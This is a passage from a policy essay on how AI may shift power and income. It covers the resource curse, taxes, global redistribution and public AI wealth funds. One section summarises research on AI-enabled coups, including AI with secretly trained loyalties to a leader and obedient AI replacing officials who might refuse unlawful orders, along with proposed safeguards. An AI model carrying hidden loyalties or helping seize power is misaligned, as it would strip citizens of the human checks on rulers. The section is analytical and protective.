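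Other countries show a similar pattern. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that became oil producers with combinations of similar countries that had no oil. Most became less democratic than their comparison group in the long run, but strong democracies did not. A study of 1,255 national leaders, described in the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing*, found that big oil discoveries helped leaders stay in office only where democracy was weak. But discoveries of other minerals helped leaders whether democracy was weak or strong, so good institutions may not protect against every kind of windfall.

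Norway's experience is encouraging, but AI might be a harder test than oil was. About 70 percent of Norway's public revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and oil didn't replace its nurses, soldiers or tax officials, so Norwegians kept their leverage as well as having strong institutions. No country has shown that such institutions can survive when the government hardly needs its people.

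### How AI income differs from oil income

Some differences between AI and oil make the danger greater, and others make AI a poor fit for the theory:

| | Oil | AI | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supply** | Runs out | Keeps improving | Governments have less reason to prepare for a time when they need workers again |
| **Mobility** | Stays in the ground | Companies can copy models abroad and move profits | Owners can resist taxes more easily |
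| **Ownership** | Mostly foreign companies, then governments | Mostly American and Chinese companies | Other governments may get little of the money |
| **Skilled staff** | Needs relatively few | Still needs researchers, chip makers and electricians | A small group keeps some leverage until AI can do its work |
| **Other workers** | Leaves most state jobs to people | Could replace soldiers and officials | Fewer people can refuse an order |

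Foreign ownership matters most outside the United States and China. Before the 1970s, oil did not strengthen rulers much when foreign companies kept the profits. A country that buys its AI from abroad might avoid the rentier trap for the same reason, but it would lose taxes on wages and gain little in return. Oil states solved this problem by seizing the wells. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would get the chips, but the company could refuse to supply its next model.

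In the countries where the AI companies are based, the money goes to the companies before the state. Their governments would need those companies much as they now need workers, and the companies could demand political favours in return. The companies would also have more bargaining power than an oil producer tied to its oil field, because they could threaten to build their next data centre elsewhere. A government that answers to a few large taxpayers is a likelier danger in these countries than a ruler who answers to nobody.

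### When soldiers and officials can no longer refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could carry out a ruler's unlawful orders that people would refuse. To cancel an election, for example, a leader now needs many officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, but AI systems that took over their work might obey.

Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent. If obedient AI systems replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 81 percent. Real officials influence one another, so the true figures could be higher or lower, but even a small chance of each official refusing is a strong protection when an order needs many officials.

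The number of people rulers need to fight for them has shaped politics before. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron later allowed states to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Armies of machines could reverse that change.

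Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI with loyalties secretly trained into it, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. They propose that developers and governments design AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. In their proposal, independent experts would test AI for hidden loyalties, and no one person would control the most important systems. Several institutions would have access to powerful AI, so that bodies such as parliaments and courts could keep up with the executive.

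These safeguards have drawbacks. An army may not want a weapon that can refuse an order, especially if an enemy might trick it into refusing. Fear of a rival state could therefore lead a democratic government to remove a protection its own citizens need. A thousand copies of one model are also a weaker check than a thousand soldiers, because if one copy misclassifies an unlawful order as lawful, the others probably will too. Using models from several developers would help, as long as the models did not share weaknesses.

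### Votes, courts and numbers

Citizens who lost their jobs would keep their other means of influence. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between people, companies, governments and AI, lists voting, protest, civil disobedience, public opinion and juries that refuse to convict as people's checks on the state. None of these requires a job. If AI eliminated most wages, people who wanted to tax its owners would also greatly outnumber them. A party that promised to share the tax revenue could win elections by a wide margin.

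Formal rights have sometimes lasted long after their holders' economic importance declined. Pensioners still vote, and politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. Britain's hereditary lords kept their seats in Parliament for generations after industry overtook land as a source of wealth. But they lost their veto over most laws in 1911 and most of their seats in 1999.

Both groups had advantages that people without work might lack. Pensioners have many working voters on their side, and the lords already held power and had wealthy friends. More importantly, both relied on officials, judges and police who generally followed the law. Winning an election changes little if the people or machines that run the state still obey the loser, so the vote can make up for lost economic leverage only while somebody can enforce the result.

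Public opinion could also become a weaker check. *The Digital Gorilla* warns that AI systems can shape what people see before public institutions notice a new story spreading. Citizens can still outvote the owners of AI, but only if a majority agrees on what it wants.

### Should protections come before the leverage goes?

History suggests that citizens should seek protection while governments still need their work. In many countries, people gained the vote when they could threaten their rulers, and democracy survived oil wealth best where it was already strong. Unemployment is still low in the United States, so most people there have leverage now. If they wait for clear proof that they are losing it, they could end up asking for protection when they have little to offer in return.

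*Position* applies this argument to taxes and calls for a token tax before governments lose the incentive to pass one. But a government that no longer collected much tax on wages would have a strong reason to tax AI. It might instead lose interest in sharing the revenue, and keep the tax while cutting payments to citizens. An early tax law would not prevent that unless voters could still remove the government.

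Early action has risks too. Lawmakers don't yet know which jobs AI will replace or how companies will earn their profits, so detailed rules could soon be out of date. A law passed in good time can also fail, as one did for France's voters in 1850. Norway had 66 years of independence and stable democracy before it produced oil, and countries with weak courts today may have far less time to improve them. Drago and Laine therefore also want developers to build technology that keeps people economically useful, which would preserve people's leverage for longer.

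The most urgent protections are those that let people correct later mistakes: fair elections, independent courts, and armed forces that no single person can take over. Voters who still have these can change a tax rate that turns out to be wrong. Citizens of oil states got a second chance when the wells began to run dry and their rulers needed taxpayers again, but citizens may never get that chance with AI.

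## Which taxes could share the gains, within and between countries?

Governments tax work heavily, so a falling labour share would reduce their revenue just as more people needed their help. Faster growth might make up for the loss, but a richer public would also want more from the state.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model how automation affects public budgets in the 27 EU countries, where taxes take a larger share of wages than of capital income. If the rates were 35 and 20 percent, for example, the state would lose 15 euros for every 100 euros of income that moved from workers to owners. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 percent in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent, but the deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of output because tax revenue grows more slowly than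 the cost of the health care and education that people want as they get richer.

If governments kept public services as they are, the deficit would instead fall by 1.5 points. Automation might therefore pay for today's schools and hospitals, but not for the better ones that voters would come to expect. The model leaves out unemployment and extra help for people who lose their jobs, so public finances could be worse than it projects.

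A much larger fall in the labour share would make it impossible to rely on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that such a tax could raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes take more of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is two-thirds, the maximum is half of output. Once the labour share drops below about 29 percent, no tax on wages could raise the quarter of output that American governments now collect from all taxes. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but the company had no input into the paper.)

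### Where the income ends up

A tax works only if it reaches the people who receive the income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides the inputs to production into human thinking, AI software and physical capital, which includes computer chips and robots. People and software give the instructions, and physical capital carries them out. Instructions and physical capital aren't much use without each other, so whichever is scarcer earns more.

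| Stage | What is scarce | Who gets the income in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is a tool** | People to direct it, and equipment | Workers and owners of equipment |
| **AI does some tasks alone** | People for the remaining tasks, and equipment | The same groups, after AI companies have earned a great deal for a time |
| **AI does every essential task** | Chips and robots | Owners of chips and robots |

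AI software earns almost nothing in the long run at any stage, because companies can copy it onto every chip they have. The profits go to whoever owns the chips.

Taxes on the use of AI models could at first reduce inequality even more than a general tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies. Later they would apply to a shrinking part of the economy. A capital tax that funds equal payments to everyone reduces inequality at all three stages, and it matters most at the last, when nearly all income comes from capital.

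*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes almost the opposite. In its model, competition wipes out the profit on robots and chips, while the owners of the best AI models keep charging far more than their costs. Neither paper estimates which assumption is right. The evidence so far favours Growiec and colleagues, since AI prices have fallen quickly and much of what customers pay goes to suppliers of chips and data centres. But a developer that pulled far ahead of its rivals could keep its prices high. A government that taxed all capital income alike wouldn't have to predict which kind of owner would profit most.

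### Seven taxes compared

Whoever pays a tax to the government often passes the cost on to someone else. An AI company, for instance, might raise its prices to recover a tax on its sales.

| Tax on | Who pays by law | Who bears the cost | How people avoid it | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital income** | Companies and investors | Owners, and workers if investment falls | Moving profits abroad | Discourages investment |
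| **Wealth** | Rich residents | Mostly the same people | Undervaluing assets, emigrating | Discourages saving |
| **Consumption** | Sellers | People who spend | Cash sales, shopping abroad | Little effect on saving |
| **Land** | Landowners | Landowners | Disputing the land's value | Very little |
| **Robots** | Firms that own them | Owners and customers | Calling a robot something else | Discourages useful equipment |
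| **Computing power** | Data-centre owners | Owners and customers | Using data centres abroad | Discourages useful equipment |
| **Tokens** | AI companies | Mostly customers, if AI companies compete | Running downloaded models | Small if business use is exempt |

**Capital income.** Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return, the minimum investors need, from rent, which is anything above that. Suppose investors need 8 percent to build a data centre. If it would earn 20 percent, the government could tax most of the extra 12 points and they would still build it. But if it would earn exactly 8 percent and a tax took half of that, they wouldn't. Taxing only rents discourages less investment, but rents are hard to identify. If one AI start-up in ten succeeds, its huge profit may only cover the losses of the nine that failed.

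**Consumption.** Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes as labour's share of income falls, because capital owners who save still pay the tax when they spend their savings and returns. Poor people spend more of their income, so the tax alone takes a larger share from them, but distributing the revenue equally can reverse that. If the tax is 25 percent and people spend an average of 60,000 dollars before tax, each person can receive 15,000. Someone who spends 20,000 then pays 5,000 and gains 10,000 overall, while someone who spends 200,000 pays 50,000 and loses 35,000 overall.

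A consumption tax suits a society that cares about what people consume. It does less to limit the power of the wealthy, because a billionaire who never spends their fortune pays almost nothing and can still use it to control companies. Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than one aimed at capital.

The consumption tax would fail if AI systems came to own most capital and reinvested the proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest case, the best rate is about 4 percent of the AI systems' capital a year. If that capital starts at 100 and grows by 20 percent a year before tax, a 4 percent tax gives people 4.8 in the first year and an 11 percent tax gives them 13.2. After about 14 years, the lower tax raises more each year because it has let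 the capital grow faster. Under different assumptions about how willing people are to wait, 11 percent is the better rate. Either rate would require a government that could still collect the tax from AI systems.

**Wealth.** A 2 percent wealth tax takes half the income from a fortune that earns 4 percent, but only a tenth of the income from one that earns 20 percent. It therefore takes a relatively small share of the income from the most profitable AI investments. It can still greatly limit the concentration of wealth. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, far lower than in any real country, while income taxes and a UBI hardly change it.

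The simulation assumes that a 2 percent tax drives 4 percent of household shareholdings abroad and reduces the wealth people declare by 1.5 percent. The government would still collect about 95 percent of what it would if nobody reacted. The assumed responses are mild, and a country next to a tax haven could lose more. Shares in private AI companies are also hard to value, because nobody trades them on an exchange.

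**Land.** Nobody can move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources earn less than 5 percent of total income, so even a 100 percent tax on those earnings would raise less than a fifth of current American tax revenue. Growiec and colleagues think this share could eventually rise, because data centres and robot factories need land and energy.

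**Robots and computing power.** Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave taxes on robots and computing power until AI systems own much of the economy, because taxing useful equipment makes production more expensive. But if Growiec and colleagues are right about scarcity, these taxes would fall on the owners who gain most. Larsen and colleagues propose that governments auction permits to build robots and computing capacity, and share the proceeds among citizens. Companies would pay before they built anything, which would make evasion harder, but the permits would stay scarce only if countries agreed on limits.

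### Would a token tax reach the right people?

Several American politicians and executives proposed taxes on AI use in 2026. *Position* favours a token tax, which would add a percentage to the customer's bill. Data centre operators would use their own records to check how much AI each developer had sold.

Critics object that developers can change how they count tokens, and that prices fall so quickly that any fixed charge soon becomes too high or too low. These are good arguments against a fixed charge per token but much weaker ones against a percentage of the bill, because the tax office then needs invoices rather than token counts. But a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no bill to tax. *Position* suggests finding such firms through an international register of advanced chips, which would be far more intrusive than an ordinary sales tax.

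A larger problem is that *Position* exempts AI that businesses use, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer could then replace its claims staff with AI and pay no token tax, while someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe would pay. Such a tax can raise money, but it can't correct the tax advantage that machines have over employees, although *Position* gives correcting it as one of the main reasons for the tax. The automation tax in the layoff model addresses a firm's choice between machines and employees, but it would raise less money the more firms kept their staff because of it.

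The sums are also small so far. Dario Amodei suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from AI models. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would pay about 2 billion dollars a year, or less than 8 dollars for each American adult.

The best time to start taxing AI may depend on whose pay it lowers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy with office workers and manual workers. Suppose an accountant earns 80 and an electrician 50. AI that lowers the accountant's pay to 65 narrows the gap, so in the model the government should subsidise it. Once the accountant earns 40 and thinks about retraining as an electrician, more AI widens the gap, and the government should tax it. A UBI doesn't change this result. The model covers only inequality between workers and leaves out people who live on their investments, so a government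 worried about their wealth might want to tax AI sooner.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* instead matches taxes to particular harms from AI. Such a tax can be worthwhile even if it raises very little revenue.

### What a capital tax could pay each adult

Suppose a country produces 100,000 dollars per adult, somewhat less than the United States does. Workers get two-thirds of this and pay 30 percent tax, and owners get one-third and pay 15 percent. The government collects a quarter of output, as it does in the United States. It then taxes capital income by another 20 percentage points to pay for a UBI. If nobody saves less or moves money abroad, the yearly sums per adult are:

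| | Today | Labour share 40%, same output | Labour share 10%, output tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New tax raises** | $6,700 | $12,000 | $54,000 |
| **Needed to keep other spending at a quarter of output** | $0 | $4,000 | $25,500 |
| **Left for a UBI** | $6,700 | $8,000 | $28,500 |

Today the tax on owners would fund a UBI of about 560 dollars a month, which would help but wouldn't replace a salary. If income shifted from workers to owners without economic growth, the payment would rise by only 1,300 dollars a year, because the government would first have to replace lost wage taxes. A generous UBI therefore needs growth as well as a tax on owners.

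The first payment would also be much smaller if the tax exempted money that only replaces worn-out equipment. If that money came to 15,000 dollars per adult, the UBI would fall to about 3,700 dollars. The exemption matters more as chips that last only a few years become a larger share of capital.

A fixed payment would soon matter little in a fast-growing economy. At 10 percent growth a year, 6,700 dollars would fall from 6.7 to 2.6 percent of output per adult in a decade. Growiec and colleagues would tie the UBI to capital income, but they expect owners to lobby against that. Universal basic capital (UBC) would make the link automatic by giving people shares of the capital itself.

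Trials of regular cash payments have generally found that recipients work only slightly less and have better well-being and financial security. In one large American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. This is good evidence against the fear that most people would stop working once they had some money.

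These trials are much weaker evidence about a UBI after most jobs have gone. Participants could still look for work, and they knew that the money would stop. The payments came from outside, so researchers couldn't see how taxpayers would react to funding them, or whether rents would rise if every tenant had more to spend. No country has a permanent UBI, and the trials couldn't test whether a government would keep paying people whose work it no longer needed.

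### Countries that undercut one another

Owners can often avoid a national tax by moving their profits. Suppose two countries each tax 100 of profit at 25 percent. If one cuts its rate to 15 percent and attracts all the profit, it collects 30 and the other gets nothing. If the other then matches the cut, each collects 15 instead of the original 25. This tax competition has the same structure as the race between developers.

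AI profits are especially easy to move, because much of a model's value is intellectual property. A developer's British subsidiary might earn 100 from customers, spend 20 on local costs, and pay 75 to an affiliate in a tax haven for the right to use the model. Britain could then tax only the remaining 5 as profit.

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a global minimum tax. Multinationals with revenue above 750 million euros a year would pay at least 15 percent in every country where they made a profit. If a company paid 5 percent in one place, its home country could collect the other 10. The EU, Britain and Japan began to apply the rules in 2024, and even Bermuda introduced a 15 percent corporate tax.

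The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, backed the agreement in 2021 but never wrote the rules into its own law. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules and rely on American minimum taxes instead. Each country can still charge 15 percent on the profits these companies report there, but other countries can no longer collect the tax that a tax haven doesn't. The agreement shows that countries can limit tax competition together, but also that the most powerful country can get its companies exempted.

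### When cheap labour stops mattering

A poor country faces a deeper problem if its main advantage is low wages. For half a century, the most successful way to catch up with rich countries was to export labour-intensive goods. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes how South Korea rejected advice to specialise in rice and built up industry instead. Through exporting, East Asian countries gained jobs, tax revenue and foreign currency, and their firms learned to make more valuable products.

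If machines can make clothes as cheaply as low-paid workers, rich countries have less reason to buy clothes from abroad. Countries that export clothes then get a lower price for them and can afford fewer imports. If the price of a shirt falls from $5 to $3 while the price of wheat stays the same, a country must export five shirts to buy the wheat that three used to buy.

Korinek and Stiglitz show that this can happen even as the world gets richer. In their basic model, a new technology raises capital's share of income, and firms adopt it once capital per worker passes a threshold. If capital per worker is three times that threshold and capital's share rises from 40 to 50 percent, world output grows by about 12 percent but total wages fall by 7 percent. A country with only labour to sell becomes poorer. Its wages can recover if higher profits lead to more investment, but not if scarce land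 or minerals absorb the gains.

When the winners and losers live in the same country, the losers can ask their government for compensation. But the world has no common tax system, so nobody can tax the winners in California to support garment workers in Bangladesh.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that poor countries look instead to farming and to services such as call centres and labelling images for AI systems. They warned that machines might soon take over these service jobs too, and AI has since become much better at both. Their hopes for AI that advises farmers have held up better. Poor countries also gain as customers when AI gets cheaper, and they can download good models for free. That could improve medicine and schooling considerably, but it doesn't replace the export earnings that paid for growth in East Asia.

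### Taxing AI that foreigners own

A country that buys AI from abroad can tax its use, but it can't directly tax the income or wealth of owners who live elsewhere. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* tests several ways around this for a country like Britain. In the simulation, foreign owners of AI models receive about 13 percent of the country's output every year and use it to buy up its companies.

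| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| **No special tax** | 0% | 69% |
| **15% tax on income from robots** | 1.5% | 64% |
| **10% levy on AI sales** | 3.7% | 51% |
| **30% tax on fees paid abroad, returned to residents** | 4.0% | 40% |

The levy on sales and the tax on fees work best because they take money before it leaves the country. But the size of the foreign owners' income and how they use it are both assumptions. If they spent all of it on British goods instead of British companies, they would end up owning none of the capital. A developer with few rivals could also pass the levy on to British customers by raising its prices. Tax treaties often cap taxes on fees paid abroad well below 30 percent.

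In the untaxed case, inequality within Britain falls, because the people who get rich live abroad. A country could therefore look fairer in its own statistics while losing income and control over its companies.

Powerful countries can also retaliate. Britain has a 2 percent tax on the revenue of search engines, social media and online marketplaces, which it could in principle extend to AI. Canada dropped a similar tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. *Position* argues that a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one alone, citing the privacy and AI laws that the EU passed despite US opposition.

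### Sharing the gains across borders

Korinek and Stiglitz propose that countries use a formula to divide companies' taxable profits between them, instead of letting companies decide where their profits appear. The choice of formula could greatly change a country's share. Suppose an AI company makes 10 billion dollars, and a poor country has 2 percent of its users but only 0.2 percent of its sales. A formula based on sales would let that country tax 20 million dollars of profit, while one based on users would let it tax 200 million.

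Governments negotiated a limited version of this alongside the minimum tax. It would have let countries tax part of the unusually high profits of the largest multinationals with customers there. The treaty depended on American support and never took effect. Even if it had, it would have raised nothing from a developer like Anthropic, which made an operating loss in its latest quarter. Talks on a United Nations tax convention should finish in 2027, but the United States withdrew from them in February 2025.

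Korinek and Stiglitz also propose making new technology free or cheaper for poor countries, through public research and shorter patents. Inventors would lose little, since they earn most of their money in rich countries. This would help most with medicines and crops, and less with AI, because developers can protect their best models by keeping them secret instead of patenting them.

The most direct proposal is a universal basic income for the whole world. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a basic income for the citizens of one rich country is not really universal, though they think such payments make most sense once labour is no longer needed. One percent of world output would give every person roughly 140 dollars a year. That would matter a lot to someone who lives on 3 dollars a day, but rich countries have given well under half of one percent of their income in aid for decades. Korinek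 and Stiglitz hope self-interest will make rich countries more generous, because poor countries might turn against open trade if they saw it mainly as a way for foreign companies to take their money.

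## Should the public own part of the AI companies or their computing power?

A UBI lasts only as long as the government keeps taxing owners to pay for it, so some economists and politicians would give people assets before the gains from AI arrive. Owners will be more willing to share wealth they may never make than wealth they already have, and shareholders keep their claim on a company's profits without a new law every year.

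*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the options by how much control people get over the capital. With a universal basic income, people influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies. A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a state, can also vote as a shareholder and still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital puts the shares in people's own names.

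People could buy shares with a UBI, but some would save too little or invest badly. Trammell and Ho add that wide ownership may protect everybody, even those who would have saved anyway, because if a few people owned most of the machines, including armed drones, they might dominate everyone else.

### A promise made before the profits

One early plan asks companies to volunteer. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of any extreme profits. The part rises with a company's yearly profit, measured against the output of the whole world:

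| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| **Up to 0.1%** | 0% |
| **0.1% to 1%** | 1% |
| **1% to 10%** | 20% |
| **Above 10%** | 50% |

In one hypothetical example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It keeps the first $268 billion, then gives away $24 billion of the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion of the rest. It gives away $488 billion in total, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

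In most futures, companies would owe nothing under the clause. World output is now roughly $115 trillion, so a company would start to owe money only once its annual profit passed about $115 billion. Competition also reduces the total given away, because the brackets apply to each company separately. A single company whose profit equaled a tenth of world output would give away about 1.8 percent of world output. Ten companies that each earned a hundredth would together give away 0.09 percent, a twentieth as much, from the same total profit. The clause therefore works much better against a monopoly than against a general shift of income from workers to owners.

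The promise costs a company least while success looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning those profits every year from 2060. They put the cost of signing at about $650 million, though discounting each payment at their rate of 10 percent a year gives closer to $1.1 billion. A company that saw a 20 percent chance of the same profits starting in ten years would give up about $410 billion. American courts judge a corporate gift by how reasonable it looked when the directors promised it, and few directors could defend promising $410 billion.

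O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall than having companies promise to share it. But a promise needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and the money can go to people in other countries. O'Keefe and colleagues worry more about evasion, because a company can lower its reported profit through accounting or by spending heavily on growth. Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest quarter without trying to avoid any such promise.

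O'Keefe and colleagues name no company that had agreed to sign, and no leading developer is publicly known to have agreed since. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped investors' returns, but it dropped the cap when it needed more money.

### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants to require large AI companies to share ownership with the public, starting at once. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax on each company, paid in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. A 26 percent stake, like the one the OpenAI Foundation received, would fall to 13 percent.

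The tax would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. That includes chip makers and data-centre owners, who may earn more of the profit than the developers. A company like Google, which also sells advertising, would have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days. The fund would then own half of the AI business.

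A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors of each company as those shares allow. These directors could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most shareholder decisions, but it would need some support from other shareholders to pass its own proposals.

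The president would appoint the commissioners for five years, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. No more than four could belong to the same party. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, says the president would choose from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". But under the bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three, so if one party held both chambers, its leaders would write every list.

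Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value, minus running costs, on direct payments or on services such as health care, education and housing, but nobody would have a right to a particular sum.

### What OpenAI, Trump and Anthropic have offered

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder reports that OpenAI left the financing for policymakers and AI companies to work out. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and in August it announced grants to 14 outside projects to develop such ideas.

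A more definite offer came in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI wants other developers to give similar stakes. None is known to have agreed, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, and the government had not discussed a stake with Anthropic.

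President Trump likes the general idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said of the American people on 5 June, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President Vance said Trump prefers "pre-distribution", meaning a stake in advance, to cash payments. Trump first proposed a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Fortune (2026) found that his administration had made little progress on it. The government has instead bought stakes in individual companies, including 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by the time of OpenAI's offer.

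Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) would start with personal investment accounts. The federal government already opens accounts containing $1,000 for young children, according to Noema's *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*. Anthropic proposes extending such accounts to young adults entering work and people in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. AI companies' shares could help fund the accounts, and people could withdraw money to retrain or move.

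Anthropic wants this to begin while unemployment is still around 5 percent, because the accounts need time to grow. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $7,600 in thirty years but only $1,400 in five, little more than a week's pay for a typical full-time worker. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't compensate people who lose their jobs soon.

The framework includes a national fund with stakes in AI only as one possible response to the most severe disruption, and Anthropic isn't yet ready to recommend specific policies for that case, according to Gizmodo. Sanders's bill lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the industry leaders who "support the creation" of an AI wealth fund. This overstates their support, since both were offering ideas for discussion and neither proposed giving up half its shares.

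None of these plans had become law by late 2026. In *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expects several large public pension plans to profit from AI shares long before any national fund exists, which would benefit some Americans through their pensions.

### How much would each person get?

Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. OpenAI's 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The table divides each stake among 342 million Americans and assumes that a fund pays out 5 percent of its value every year:

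| Public stake | Value per person | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| **5% of OpenAI** | $125 | $6 |
| **5% of every company the Sanders bill covers** | $2,050 | $100 |
| **50% of every company the Sanders bill covers** | $20,500 | $1,020 |

OpenAI's gift would give each American enough for one modest restaurant meal for two. Even a public stake in half of the industry would pay each American only about $85 a month at today's values.

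Alaska has put oil revenue into its Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund now holds $91 billion, or about $123,000 for each Alaskan, six times as much per person as Sanders's fund would hold. Yet the dividend for 2026 is $1,200, about 1 percent of each Alaskan's share, partly because Alaska also uses the fund to support the state budget. At that rate, Sanders's fund would pay each person about $200.

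Alaska's dividend also varies a great deal. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The amount depends on politics as well as markets, because the legislature decides each year how much to pay. Public ownership doesn't remove that yearly vote unless the law gives people a right to a share of the money.

Sanders's fund would also struggle to raise the cash for its payments. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders own the other half. Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate and has no operating profit to distribute. The commission could choose to sell some shares, but it would gradually lose its votes.

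An article in The Fulcrum objects that a single 5 percent gift is too small and would run out. It proposes that the government keep borrowing through ten-year Treasury notes and invest the money. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and earned 7 percent, it would gain $30 billion a year, or about $88 per person, and taxpayers would carry the risk of a crash. A fund that pays the market price for its assets takes nothing from today's owners, so it must be enormous or earn very high returns to make much difference.

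### A government that owns what it regulates

OpenAI made its offer while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Axios points out that a government with a stake would have a financial interest in that decision. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the public's 5 percent stake would lose about $4 billion. If a strict new law cut the whole industry's value by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

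The federal government already faces a version of this conflict because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. With shares, though, officials would see a decision's effect on the price the same afternoon, and a stake in only one developer would give them a reason to favour it over its rivals. Equal stakes in every developer would remove that favouritism, but the government would still have a reason to be lenient with the whole industry.

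A common owner might also slow the race by easing the prisoner's dilemma between developers, and Sanders's commission would own half of every large American developer. However, the bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competitors' behavior. This protects customers from price-fixing, but it would probably also stop the commission from arranging a joint delay.

### If the shares are overpriced, or investors leave

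AI shares may be worth much less than investors now pay for them. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses, because the public would have paid nothing for its shares. But people who relied on the payments would still lose income. Futurism likewise complains that OpenAI's plan would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts.

As insurance against losing work to AI, though, AI shares have an advantage over safer assets. An office worker is most likely to need help if AI succeeds, which is also when the shares should be worth most. If AI disappoints, the shares lose value but she probably keeps her job. The insurance would fail if the profits went to companies outside the fund, or if share prices crashed during a wave of layoffs. That could well happen if employers wait for a recession to replace people with AI.

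A large levy could also reduce investment. Critics told The Center Square that Sanders's bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, AI isn't like oil, because its value depends on companies continuing to invent things. Sanders answers that AI's value comes from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, so the companies are already using a public resource. That is a good argument that they owe the public something, but it doesn't establish that they owe half, or that investors would accept a levy that large.

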